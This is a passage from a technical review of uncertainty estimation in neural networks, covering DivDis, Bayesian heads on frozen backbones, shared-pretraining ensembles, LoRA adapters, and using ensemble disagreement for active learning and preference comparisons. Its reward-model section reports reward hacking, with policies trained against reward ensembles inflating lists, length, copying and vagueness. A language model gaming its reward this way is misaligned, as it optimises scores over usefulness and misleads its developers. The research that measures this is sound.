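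Retraining also requires labelled examples that separate the cues. It replaces one head with a better one, but measuring uncertainty requires both heads before those labels are available. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) addresses this with a method called DivDis, which trains several heads on a shared backbone to fit the labelled data and make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled images. A few additional labels then identify the best head.

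The method measures independence by the mutual information between the labels that two heads predict across the unlabelled images. This differs from the disagreement measure used elsewhere, which relates one input's label to the weights. If the unlabelled photographs contain cows and camels equally often on grass and sand, a shape head and a background head have a mutual information of 0. Two shape heads have 1 bit, as do a shape head and a head that always gives the opposite answer, so the method doesn't reward heads merely for contradicting each other.

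DivDis depends heavily on the unlabelled images. If these images also show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, the shape and background heads always agree and their mutual information is 1 bit. The penalty would then push one head towards some other distinction, possibly an irrelevant one. DivDis does show that heads sharing a backbone can learn different explanations. But it trains the backbone along with the heads, so its success does not show that a frozen backbone would have supplied both cues.

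### Bayesian heads on a frozen ResNet

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) tests whether label noise raises the right kind of uncertainty in a head on frozen features. Toure and Stephens replaced between 10% and 50% of CIFAR-10's training labels at random. This noise should mainly raise the mean entropy of the sampled predictions and leave their disagreement roughly unchanged. They divided the percentage rise in disagreement by the percentage rise in mean entropy, so a ratio of 0 means that noise does not affect disagreement and a ratio of 1 means that both rise by the same percentage. The table gives absolute values.

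| Labels replaced | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian training of the whole network | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Bayesian head on a frozen ResNet | 1.830 | 1.344 | 0.991 | 0.832 | 0.737 |

With the frozen backbone, label noise strongly increases the network's apparent ignorance. Toure and Stephens attribute this to features that were not trained to give calibrated variance. Their comparison doesn't quite isolate the training regime as the cause, although they say it does, because architecture, pretraining and the number of random weights also change. The network with Bayesian training throughout is a small convolutional one, while the frozen backbone is a much larger pretrained ResNet (the paper gives its depth as 50 layers in one place and 18 in another).

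A short calculation suggests another possible cause. For two classes with mean probability μ and a small logit variance v, the approximation that Toure and Stephens use for disagreement becomes

μ(1 − μ)v/2

If label noise lowers μ from 0.99 to 0.75 and v does not change, disagreement rises 19-fold and entropy about 10-fold, which gives a ratio of 2.0. If the data instead determine v, as in the Laplace formula of section 2, v falls in proportion to 1/(μ(1 − μ)) and the ratio is 0. A head whose variance responds too little to the labels could therefore produce ratios like those in the table, even on excellent features.

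The experiment also provides little evidence about rival explanations, because random label changes do not create a conflict between cues such as shape and background. But it shows that disagreement among heads on a frozen backbone can be large for the wrong reason. Toure and Stephens cite concurrent work that similarly found that pretrained deep ensembles separate noise from ignorance less well than ensembles trained from scratch. Pretraining may therefore contribute to the problem even when no weights are frozen.

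### How strongly the features must encode a difference

Together, the theory and the experiments support the claim that a head can express only differences that the features encode. Whether a backbone encodes the needed differences depends on the task. For example, the same ResNet might separate cows from their backgrounds but fail to distinguish two kinds of skin lesion.

If the backbone encodes a cue only faintly, a Bayesian head with an ordinary prior gives almost no probability to explanations that rely on it. Suppose backbone C represents the background at a tenth of its earlier strength, so a cow on grass is at (1, 0.1) and a cow on a beach is at (1, −0.1). A linear head could still use either cue, but for the cow on a beach, the Bayesian head now predicts 0.97 with a variance of 0.05. This variance is five times that for a familiar cow, which is enough to rank the photograph as unusual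 but far too small to represent the background explanation, whose prediction of −1 is almost nine standard deviations away. Relying on the background would require a weight of about 10, which is extremely unlikely under the prior.

Rescaling every feature direction to the same variance would strengthen the faint cue, but it would also amplify irrelevant variation. Last-layer retraining can't by itself reveal that a cue is too faint, because enough labelled examples can overcome the prior. Retraining can therefore succeed on features that give a Bayesian head too little uncertainty before it has those examples.

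Low-rank adapters relax the condition because they can change the features, so they might recover a background cue that the backbone discards. But fine-tuning provides little training signal for this when shape already fits every training photograph.

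## How much disagreement survives a shared pretrained backbone

Whether a backbone encodes a particular rival explanation depends on the task, but researchers can measure how much sharing a backbone reduces disagreement on average. They train some models from one pretrained backbone and others from separate ones, then compare how much the predictions differ within each group. Sceptics expect models that share a backbone to agree too much. If pretraining left a mistake in the backbone, every head or adapter fitted to it starts with that mistake and keeps it unless the fine-tuning data contradict it. The models then agree on a wrong answer, and a user who treats disagreement as the measure of uncertainty will mistake their agreement for evidence that the answer is right.

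Suppose a model's error on some input is the sum of three independent parts: one common to every model trained on this kind of data, with variance 6; one that depends on the pretraining run, with variance 3; and one that depends on the fine-tuning run, with variance 1. Separately pretrained ensemble members then differ from each other with variance 3 + 1 = 4, while members that start from the same pretrained weights differ with variance 1, a quarter as much. Averaging many members leaves an error variance of 6 if they were pretrained separately and 9 if they share pretrained weights. In both cases, experiments that measure disagreement between members cannot detect the common part, however many members there are.

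### Reward models with the same and different pretraining

An early controlled test used reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to select answers or to train the language model, which can then exploit flaws in the scoring, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent it. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights), varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Fine-tuning changed all the weights, so reward models with the same pretraining seed started from the same pretrained weights but did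 not share a frozen backbone.

On ordinary test data, the seeds hardly mattered, and the standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 models was at most 1.2 percentage points. The models differed more when one reward model, the ranker, selected its highest-scoring answer from many candidates and the other models scored that answer. The table shows the average scores for the ranker's top choice among 64 summaries and among 32 digital assistant replies.

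| Task and model size | Ranker's own score | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

The ranker scores the answer it picks too highly, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours answers whose error is positive. For summaries at 3 billion weights, models with different pretraining from the ranker score the chosen answer 0.53 lower than the ranker does. Models with the same pretraining score it only 0.25 lower, so they reveal 47% as much overrating. Across both tasks and all three model sizes, this percentage ranges from 27% to 59%, and it rises with model size on each task.

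Less disagreement is lost when it is measured by the models' choices. When two 3-billion-weight models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they did not. Random picks would match 6% of the time. Models that shared pretraining disagreed 43% of the time rather than 60%, so they kept 72% of the disagreement. Across both tasks and the smallest and largest model sizes, this share ranges from 55% to 80%.

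Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked agreement between reward models while training a language model against one of them. At intervals they sampled five summaries per post and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models, which is 1 when both put the summaries in the same order. The correlation fell during training, and fell most when the penalty for departing from the language model's starting behaviour was weak. It was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining. Training had moved the summaries away from the examples on which people had stated preferences, so the preference data did less to make the reward models agree.

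The performance of five-model ensembles reflected the difference in diversity. When the best of 64 summaries was picked by the average score of five separately pretrained 3-billion-weight reward models, it beat the original language model's summary 90.0% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% with five models from one pretraining run and 85.3% with a single model. Ensembles that shared a pretraining run therefore kept a bit under half of the benefit over a single model on summarization, and about 70% on the assistant task.

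### Fine-tuned models stay close to their common start

Work on image classifiers helps explain why. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks and measured accuracy along the straight line between one network's weights and another's. When the networks came from the same pretrained checkpoint, accuracy stayed high along the whole line. Those networks were in one connected region of good solutions, which the paper calls the pre-train basin.

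Ensembles of five networks fine-tuned from a single checkpoint were less accurate than ensembles fine-tuned from five separately pretrained ones on every dataset. The gap was 0.17 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was already near 98%, and as much as 2.4 on SUN-397, a set of scene photographs. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried to close the gap by raising the learning rate again after fine-tuning, so that members would move farther apart. Moving them a moderate distance helped, and the best version reached 64.2% on SUN-397, compared with 62.2% for ordinary fine-tuning from one checkpoint and 64.7% for five checkpoints. But members that left the basin lost the benefit of pretraining, and the ensemble got worse.

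Language models behave similarly. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists three sources of randomness when several copies of BERT are fine-tuned: the new output layer, the order of the data and dropout. The fine-tuned weights tend to stay near their starting values, and an ensemble of the copies usually improves only a little on a single copy. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) found that with little fine-tuning data, varying the pretraining makes better ensembles than varying the fine-tuning. This finding counts against the argument in section 4 that scarce data make the adapter weights the right ones to treat as random.

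### Separating spread from shared error

These comparisons measure accuracy or choices. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement in the units of the training loss, which lets them compare it with the error that remains. Their measure is the spread from section 4, average member loss minus pooled loss. They pool by averaging the members' log probabilities and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1:

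q(y) = (1/Z) exp( (1/S) Σ log qₛ(y) )

Here S is the number of members and Z is the sum that does the rescaling. The pooled loss on the correct token y is −log q(y), which equals the members' average loss plus log Z. The spread is therefore −log Z. It depends on the predictions alone, so one can compute it for a new input without knowing the answer. (Ordinary averaging of probabilities gave similar trends, as did mutual information.)

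Let L̄ be the members' average loss, L(q) the loss of the pool and E the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Then

L̄ − E = [L̄ − L(q)] + [L(q) − E]

The left side is the error that a better model could remove. The first bracket is the spread, and the second is the error the members share, which remains after pooling.

Suppose the correct answer is certain and two members give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. The pool gives the answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. This loss is the shared error, and the remaining 0.51 of the mean loss is the spread. If both members had given the answer a probability of 0.1, the shared error would be larger, at 2.30, but the spread would be zero.

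### The branching law

To find out how shared training affects spread, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that predict text one byte at a time. They saved each model at several points during training and trained a branch from each point on the remaining data in a new order, updating all the weights. They paired each branch with its original run. For reference, they also trained pairs with different starting weights and data orders from the beginning.

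Let b be the amount of training before the branch and T the total. The share of the reference pair's spread that the branched pair loses is approximately

0.857 (b/T)^0.445

The exponent is close to one half, so the loss rises steeply at first. The table applies the formula and also lists the training compute that a pair saves by sharing, which is half the shared part.

| Training shared before the branch | Spread lost | Compute saved |
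|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 31% | 5% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 82% | 45% |

Sharing half of training loses nearly two thirds of the spread but saves only a quarter of the compute. Larger ensembles can save almost half the compute at the same branching point, but they still need far more than a set of adapters.

The measured branches shared between 0.5% and 62.5% of training, so the last row is an extrapolation. The formula also fails at b = T, where it gives a loss of 86% even though two copies of a finished model are identical and have no spread. Fine-tuning happens very close to b = T, since it usually adds only a tiny fraction to the pretraining compute, and it also changes the data. The formula supports the claim that late branches are much less diverse, but it can't predict how much two fine-tuned models will disagree.

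### Adapters on a late checkpoint

For the adapter test, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze each model after 62.5% of training and trained two LoRA adapters on the remaining text, with different random initializations and data orders. The full-parameter pair for comparison is again the original run and one branch from the same point. The table gives the spread of each pair as a percentage of the spread between independent seeds. The adapter ranks are 8, d/8 and d/2, where d is the network's width.

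| Model size (weights) | Full branch | Rank 8 | Rank d/8 | Rank d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 25% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| 6.3 million | 28% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| 21 million | 31% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| 50 million | 32% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| 170 million | 38% | 10% | 14% | 18% |

Full-parameter branches keep 25–38% of the spread, and adapter pairs keep 9–18%. Freezing the backbone therefore removes more than half of the spread that a late branch would otherwise keep. Higher rank always lowered the individual adapters' loss, but it did not reliably increase disagreement, and on the smallest model disagreement fell slightly.

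Full branches keep a larger share of the disagreement as models grow, because the spread between independent seeds shrinks with size while the spread between late branches barely does. If the two fitted trends continued, full branches of an 8-billion-weight model would keep about 55%. This extrapolates from five sizes, with one pair at each, to a model almost fifty times larger than the largest tested, so it supports little more than caution about the exact percentages. Rank-8 adapters show no such trend. In a model of width 4096, rank 8 is a smaller fraction of the width than in any of these experiments.

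The pooled adapter pairs also predicted worse than a single model whose weights had all been trained further. Their loss was 0.010 to 0.044 bits per byte higher at every size and rank. Low spread within a pair thus did not mean that the adapters had less left to learn.

### Rewarding members for disagreeing

If shared training removes disagreement, a developer might explicitly train the members to disagree, as the covariance penalty in section 3 does for heads. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a term to each late branch's loss that rewarded predictions different from those of the original run, which trained as usual. The table gives results in bits per byte for the smallest model in the previous table.

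| Pair | Average member loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late branch, no reward | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Late branch, half-strength reward | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Late branch, full-strength reward | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent seeds | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

At full strength, the reward raises spread to two thirds of the independent pair's but closes only about 3% of the gap in pooled loss. If the added disagreement were as informative as the independent pair's, most of that gap should close. Across four model sizes, the full-strength reward multiplied spread by 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' higher average loss offset between 93% and 106% of the increase. With ordinary averaging of probabilities, pooled loss got worse at every size.

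Pairs rewarded for disagreeing differ mainly because one member has come to predict worse, whereas independent members differ without being any worse individually. This is firmer evidence than the detection scores in section 3 that a loss term can manufacture disagreement, because spread and pooled loss are in the same units here and the accounting is exact. The result covers only one kind of reward, applied late to one member of each pair, so a penalty that pushes heads apart on well-chosen unlabelled data could still do better.

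### The reply from fine-tuning

The largest model in these experiments had only 170 million weights. Each setting had one original run and one pair, so we can't estimate how much the percentages would vary if the training were repeated. The adapters and the full branches also differed in more than the number of weights they could change. The full branches kept the state of their optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, while the adapters started fresh with a different optimizer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose the adapters' learning rate on the smallest model and kept it for the others. They acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate rank as the cause of the difference.

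The most important limitation is that the adapters continued pretraining. In practice, people fine-tune adapters on a new task, often with many passes through a small dataset, and they care about disagreement on that task rather than on the next byte of web text. Two adapters that continue pretraining on the same long stream of text are likely to learn the same things, whereas fine-tuning on a few hundred questions constrains what they learn much less. In support of adapter ensembles, LoRA-Ensemble reports more diverse members than full fine-tuning produced, although the networks used for comparison also shared a backbone.

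The reward models also offer some support. They kept 55–80% of their disagreement about the best answer, but this isn't directly comparable with the share of spread that the byte-level branches kept. Spread behaves like a variance, so halving every difference between two models cuts it to a quarter, while the chance that they choose different answers only roughly halves, at least when the differences are small. Squaring the reward models' shares gives a rough equivalent of 30–64%, which is still higher than the 25–38% for full branches, although the ranges overlap.

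So fine-tuning on a new task probably preserves more diversity than continued pretraining. The reward models could change all their weights, so we can't tell from them how much diversity remains when the backbone is frozen. None of these three studies compares adapters on one backbone with adapters spread over several separately pretrained backbones, all fine-tuned on the same task. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, so this comparison would need no new pretraining.

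### Errors that separate pretraining does not remove

A retained share of 10% or 40% is relative to the disagreement between networks trained from independent seeds, which itself reveals far from all of their error. These networks usually share a training corpus, architecture and objective, so they make many of the same mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that language models trained against ensembles of separately pretrained reward models still took some habits too far. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data contained a list. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers did. On a second task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because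 a vague summary is harder to get wrong.

In each case all the ensemble's members gave the habit high scores, so the developer could not have detected the problem from their disagreement. Taking the median or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean cannot correct an error that every member makes. On the factual consistency task, separate pretraining gave hardly any advantage over separate fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble is informative near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that its members extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

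Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the shared part for public families of language models trained with several seeds. In the Delphi family, spread made up 9% of the removable error at 447 million weights and 14% at 9.7 billion. Across all the families, it made up 5% to 15%. These percentages depend on the assumed value of E, which nobody knows. They use the lowest loss that any tested model achieved, so the true E should be no higher and the true percentages would be smaller. With the lowest value of E that the researchers considered plausible, the 14% becomes 9%.

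In the smallest byte-level model, the spread between independent seeds is about 6% of the removable error, compared with 1.6% between late branches and roughly 0.6% between adapters. Most of the removable error is therefore missed even when the models don't share a backbone. This weakens the sceptics' position in one respect, because it means the compute-intensive ensemble they use as the standard also misses most of the error. But it doesn't support treating low disagreement among adapters as a sign that the model's answer is reliable.

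Ensemble members that differ in more than their random seed may disagree more. At a billion weights, pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size, which differ in training data and procedure, had a somewhat higher spread than the seed ensembles of the other families. The comparison is loose because the families also differ from each other. Still, a user who wants disagreement about assumptions that members built from one model would share could consider pooling existing models from different developers, which requires no additional pretraining.

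### Disagreement shrinks in larger models

Even separately trained models disagree less as they get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and proposes averaging as an explanation. He divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and treated each group's averaged prediction as one member. As the groups grew from 1 network to 12, the mutual information between the label and the choice of group fell towards zero, including on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. Detecting those photographs by their mutual information also became slightly less accurate.

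If the predictions of single networks have variance σ², the averages of groups of M networks have variance σ²/M. Small disagreements are nearly proportional to variance, so the groups disagree with each other about 1/M as much as single networks do. By the chain rule from section 1, the total disagreement is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the disagreement within them, so grouping moves disagreement from the first part to the second without reducing the total.

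Kirsch hypothesises that a wide network does something similar internally, averaging over many units that would give different answers on their own. Its output would then already resemble an ensemble's, and separately trained copies would look alike. In a test on handwritten digits, ensembles of wider networks did have lower mutual information at similar accuracy, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing. He then learned masks that cut one wide network into ten smaller ones, and these disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks. However, the procedure rewarded the masks for being different, so it may have created some of this disagreement, as in the previous experiments. Using the ten parts together to detect unfamiliar images also worked less well than using the entropy of the single network they came from.

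Kirsch tried a simpler version on large pretrained image classifiers, which normally average their features over all regions of a picture. He removed that step so that each region gives its own prediction, and treated the regions as the ensemble. For the ResNet-type networks, rejecting the images on which regions disagreed most left a more accurate set than rejecting those with the highest entropy under the ordinary network, but calibration was worse and temperature scaling helped the ordinary network most. Regions can disagree simply because the object occupies only some of them. Kirsch describes the results as mixed and says they do not prove that internal averaging causes the collapse. He did not test language models.

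A larger model also has less left to be uncertain about, so falling disagreement is not necessarily a fault. In the language model families, a tenfold increase in size reduced spread by 17% to 37%, depending on the family. The shared error fell faster in every family, so spread made up a growing share of the removable error. If that continues, disagreement between separately pretrained models will become smaller but more informative with scale. This trend again depends on E, and it would reverse in the public families if text were perfectly predictable, which it is not. On handwritten digits, accuracy stayed about the same while disagreement fell, so Kirsch's worry about understated uncertainty has more force there.

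### Whether spread locates the errors

Disagreement can be useful even when it accounts for only a small part of the total error, provided it is largest where the error is largest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues checked this one context at a time. The true next-token probabilities are unknown, so they used a larger model as a stand-in and defined the error as the average KL divergence from its prediction to the members' predictions. They then fit a line to predict this error from either the spread across members or the entropy of a single member. The table gives the R² of these fits on held-out contexts for the largest models in each family. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

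| Models | Spread | Entropy of one member |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three seeds | 0.351 | 0.265 |
| DataDecide, three seeds | 0.273 | 0.127 |
| Delphi, three seeds | 0.347 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pair | 0.536 | 0.096 |

Entropy is high wherever text is hard to predict, even where no model could do better, such as at the first word of a new sentence. Spread is less affected by this unavoidable uncertainty, and it does better than entropy in all four rows. The result favours the sceptics' view of what is at stake, because spread provides information that is missing from a single model's probabilities and that is largely lost with a shared backbone.

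The widest margin, 0.536 against 0.096, comes from a pair of models from two generations, so it does not show how well random seeds would do. The stand-in for that pair is a larger Qwen2.5 model, which may share mistakes with one or both members. Part of the fit is also guaranteed by arithmetic, because the average divergence from the stand-in to the members equals the spread plus the divergence from the stand-in to the pool. The spread is therefore being used to predict a sum that contains it. In the byte-level models, entropy predicted the error better than spread did at every size. The study measured adapters only in those models, and it did not test whether the little spread that adapters keep is larger where the error is larger.

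## What cheap uncertainty adds to calibration and decisions

Even weak disagreement among models that share a backbone would be useful if it led to better decisions. The objection in section 1 is that the lightweight methods mostly have the same effect as temperature scaling. The best way to test this is on tasks in which someone acts on the disagreement itself, for example by using it to choose which questions people should label or which answers they should compare.

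### One larger network instead of an ensemble

Some doubts extend to full ensembles. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, trained five copies each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and of three on ImageNet, and combined the copies into ensembles. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p by

U(p) = 1 − Σ p(y)²

which is 0 when the model is certain. Like entropy, it splits into two parts. An ensemble's uncertainty equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between their probabilities, summed over classes. For the three members in section 1, which gave one class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the parts are 0.29 and 0.21.

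The variance between the ensemble members' predictions was higher on images from shifted datasets than on ordinary test images, which is the usual argument for ensembles. But the members were also individually less certain about the shifted images. When Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same. In these tests, disagreement therefore added almost no evidence of a shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

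They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network that had about the same Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. On every image, the members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's equals the variance of the members' predictions, which therefore measures how much averaging helps on that image. The wider network improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images where averaging helped. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble diversity captures nothing that a larger network can't. They report similar results for dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO.

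The shifted datasets all kept the original classes, so the study provides little evidence about recognising new kinds of object. Finding the images on which a wider network will do better also requires comparing two models. Someone choosing images to label needs that information beforehand, and can get it from the variance. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using ensembles to get better probabilities than against using disagreement to find where a model could improve.

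### Adapter methods against temperature scaling

Samplawski and colleagues ran the same tests on the adapter methods of section 4, using recent models: Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion that also accept images. Each method used rank-8 adapters on two matrices in every attention layer and on the output layer. The sampling methods drew ten samples, the ensemble had ten adapters, and the results are means over four random seeds.

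The table shows each dataset's "headroom", the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning with an adapter. In Circuit Logic, the model must work out the output of a logic circuit drawn in text characters. SLAKE has questions about medical scans, and MathVerse has mathematics problems with diagrams. In SymbolicRegressionQA, which Samplawski and colleagues created, the model sees a plotted curve and must choose which of four formulas produced it.

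| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, challenge | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| WinoGrande, small | 51.1% | 76.0% | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| Circuit Logic | 38.7% | 84.2% | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| SLAKE | 78.9% | 89.2% | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 67.3% | 96.6% | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| MathVerse | 50.2% | 51.3% | 1.75 | 4.76 |

On ARC, the model already answered most questions correctly, so a Bayesian adapter could do little except adjust its confidence. MathVerse also leaves little room for improvement, because the model lacks the necessary knowledge and the training set doesn't provide it. On WinoGrande and SLAKE, fine-tuning improved accuracy but worsened NLL, so the model learned the task but became overconfident.

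Samplawski and colleagues tested calibration on OpenBookQA, another dataset with little room for improvement. Temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB at every model size, and accuracy hardly differed between methods. BLoB's clear advantage on the same dataset with LLaMA-2-7B (section 4) may therefore depend on the base model. Larger Qwen3 models were better calibrated than smaller ones before any correction.

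The amount of training data mattered more. WinoGrande comes in nested training sets from extra small to large, and Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on each. With small sets, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than an ordinary adapter, but the differences among all the methods shrank as the sets grew. This supports the argument in section 4 that Bayesian adapters are most useful when fine-tuning data are scarce.

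A robustness test added random noise to the SLAKE scans, with a standard deviation of up to 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy fell for every method. On the noisiest scans, ordinary adapters still had low entropy on their wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy on theirs. Temperature scaling again did about as well, which is unsurprising because lowering confidence on every answer also raises entropy on the wrong ones. A better test of the Bayesian methods would be whether their uncertainty rises more on wrong answers than on right ones.

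Samplawski and colleagues advise users who mainly want a well-calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and fit a temperature. In doing so, they largely concede the sceptics' point about calibration. But the validation set requires labelled examples held out from training, and a user with a few dozen may prefer to train on all of them.

### Disagreement as a guide to labelling

Temperature scaling adjusts the prediction of a single member, so the disagreement formula from section 1 gives H(p) − H(p) = 0 for every temperature T. On two-option questions, T also doesn't change which questions are most uncertain. The model's probability is s(z/T), where s is the logistic function and z is the difference between the two logits, so the question with the smallest |z| is the most uncertain at any T. Someone who labels the most uncertain questions first would label the same ones with or without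 scaling. With more than two options, scaling can change the order.

Samplawski and colleagues used active learning on SymbolicRegressionQA to test the value of disagreement, with the 8-billion-weight image model. They started with ten random questions. In every round they trained an adapter from scratch, scored the unlabelled questions and added the ten with the highest scores to the training set. They scored questions by disagreement (BALD) for the Bayesian methods and by entropy for the single-prediction methods, including temperature scaling.

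Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA then had a better NLL than the single-prediction methods. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by the adapter ensemble and TFB, while BLoB did no better than dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA did poorly because a few dozen questions are not enough to estimate the curvature. They think active learning is a clearer use for Bayesian adapters than the older calibration tests.

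Each method in the comparison both chooses its questions and learns from them, so a better result could come from either. A method that overfits less on a few dozen questions would have a better NLL even if it chose them at random. Samplawski and colleagues attribute ScalaBL's success to its small random part acting as a regularizer, which has nothing to do with choosing better questions. Training an ordinary adapter on the questions that ScalaBL chose would help to separate the two effects. A benefit from choosing better questions can't be taken for granted, because in the BERT experiments of section 5 that combined several methods, choosing by disagreement was hardly better than choosing by entropy.

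### Choosing which answers people compare

Reward models like those in section 7 learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Each comparison costs money, so a reward model that could select the most useful pairs to compare would save a lot of it.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this with Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. Nano generated 100 answers to each prompt, and the program chose two for a rater to compare. The rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences. The reward model that estimated uncertainty was a separate ensemble of ten small nonlinear heads on Nano's frozen features, each penalized for moving far from its random starting weights. The same group developed the epinet, but this ensemble is like those in section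 3.

The program chose pairs by one of four rules:

- Passive choice takes two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward head and favours high predicted rewards, picking an answer with probability proportional to exp(reward/τ).
- Infomax picks the pair for which the predicted preference varies most across the heads.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two heads at random and takes each one's favourite answer, drawing again if the favourites are the same.

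To compare the rules, Dwaracherla and colleagues had the trained reward model pick the best of 100 new answers and recorded how often the simulated rater preferred that answer to an ordinary one from Nano. Double Thompson sampling did best and needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the level that passive choice reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early but later fell far behind.

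Infomax can waste comparisons on poor answers. Suppose five heads give answers A, B, C and D rewards of 2, 1, −3 and −6, and the other five give them 1, 2, −6 and −3. The predicted chance that C beats D is 0.95 for the first five heads and 0.05 for the others, while the predicted chance that A beats B is 0.73 and 0.27. Infomax chooses to compare C and D because the heads disagree more about that pair, even though every head gives both answers low rewards. Double Thompson sampling compares A and B, because each head gives its highest reward to one of them.

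The experiment is close to a direct test of the sceptics' view. Boltzmann exploration uses a single prediction with an adjustable temperature, τ, and Dwaracherla and colleagues tried values from zero to 1,000. Even with the best value, it was far less efficient than double Thompson sampling. The ten heads were hardly better than one at predicting individual preferences but much better on joint log-loss, so their advantage did not come from better ordinary predictions. Making the single head up to 16 times wider did not help substantially, although this tested only prediction, not exploration.

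Infomax also used ten heads but ended well below double Thompson sampling, so the extra parameters alone cannot explain the result. Training ten heads on passively chosen pairs would show how much the heads contribute apart from the choice of pairs. The task also had the ambiguity that the ImageNet and BERT tests of epinets lacked. If the simulated rater judged the same pair twice, it would give the same verdict only 62% of the time on average, about what a 75–25 split of opinion would produce.

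Asghari and colleagues later applied the idea to the larger Gemma model mentioned in section 5, using 100 heads to represent uncertainty and 200,000 training prompts. Their baseline was offline training, which collects all the comparisons on answers from the original model before training on them. Their method instead updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. It generates 16 answers to each prompt and selects for comparison the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the heads. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it performed as well as offline training did with 200,000.

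Uncertainty accounts for only part of this tenfold saving, since updating the model continually also helps. A version with continual updates but randomly chosen pairs did better than offline training, and choosing pairs by uncertainty improved results much further. Extra parameters probably don't explain that improvement, since replacing the linear reward head with a nonlinear one did not help the other versions. The language model learned from a separate reward head, so the 100 uncertain heads could influence it only through the choice of pairs.

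That isolates the effect of choosing pairs, but there may be other good ways to choose them besides using the heads. Asghari and colleagues illustrate their rule with pairs selected before the reward model had been trained on any comparisons. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the heads varied most on "positive" against "Neutral" and least on "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." The heads still had random weights, so their variation reflected differences in the answers' features, not anything learned about human preferences. A rule that picked the two most dissimilar answers might capture part of the benefit, so it would be a useful baseline.

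Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, by extending the curve for offline training from 200,000 comparisons to a billion. In both studies, a simulated rather than human rater supplied the comparisons and also judged the final answers, so a model that learned the rater's quirks would score well.

### Language models as ensemble members

Instead of a separate reward model, the language model itself can express the uncertainty. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, start from a known result about training with a penalty for departing from the original model π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty and r(a) the reward for answer a, the best trained model is

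π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

Solving for the reward gives r(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) plus a constant. Every trained model therefore implies a reward function, and an ensemble of models implies several. Randomly choosing a member of the ensemble for each answer is a form of Thompson sampling.

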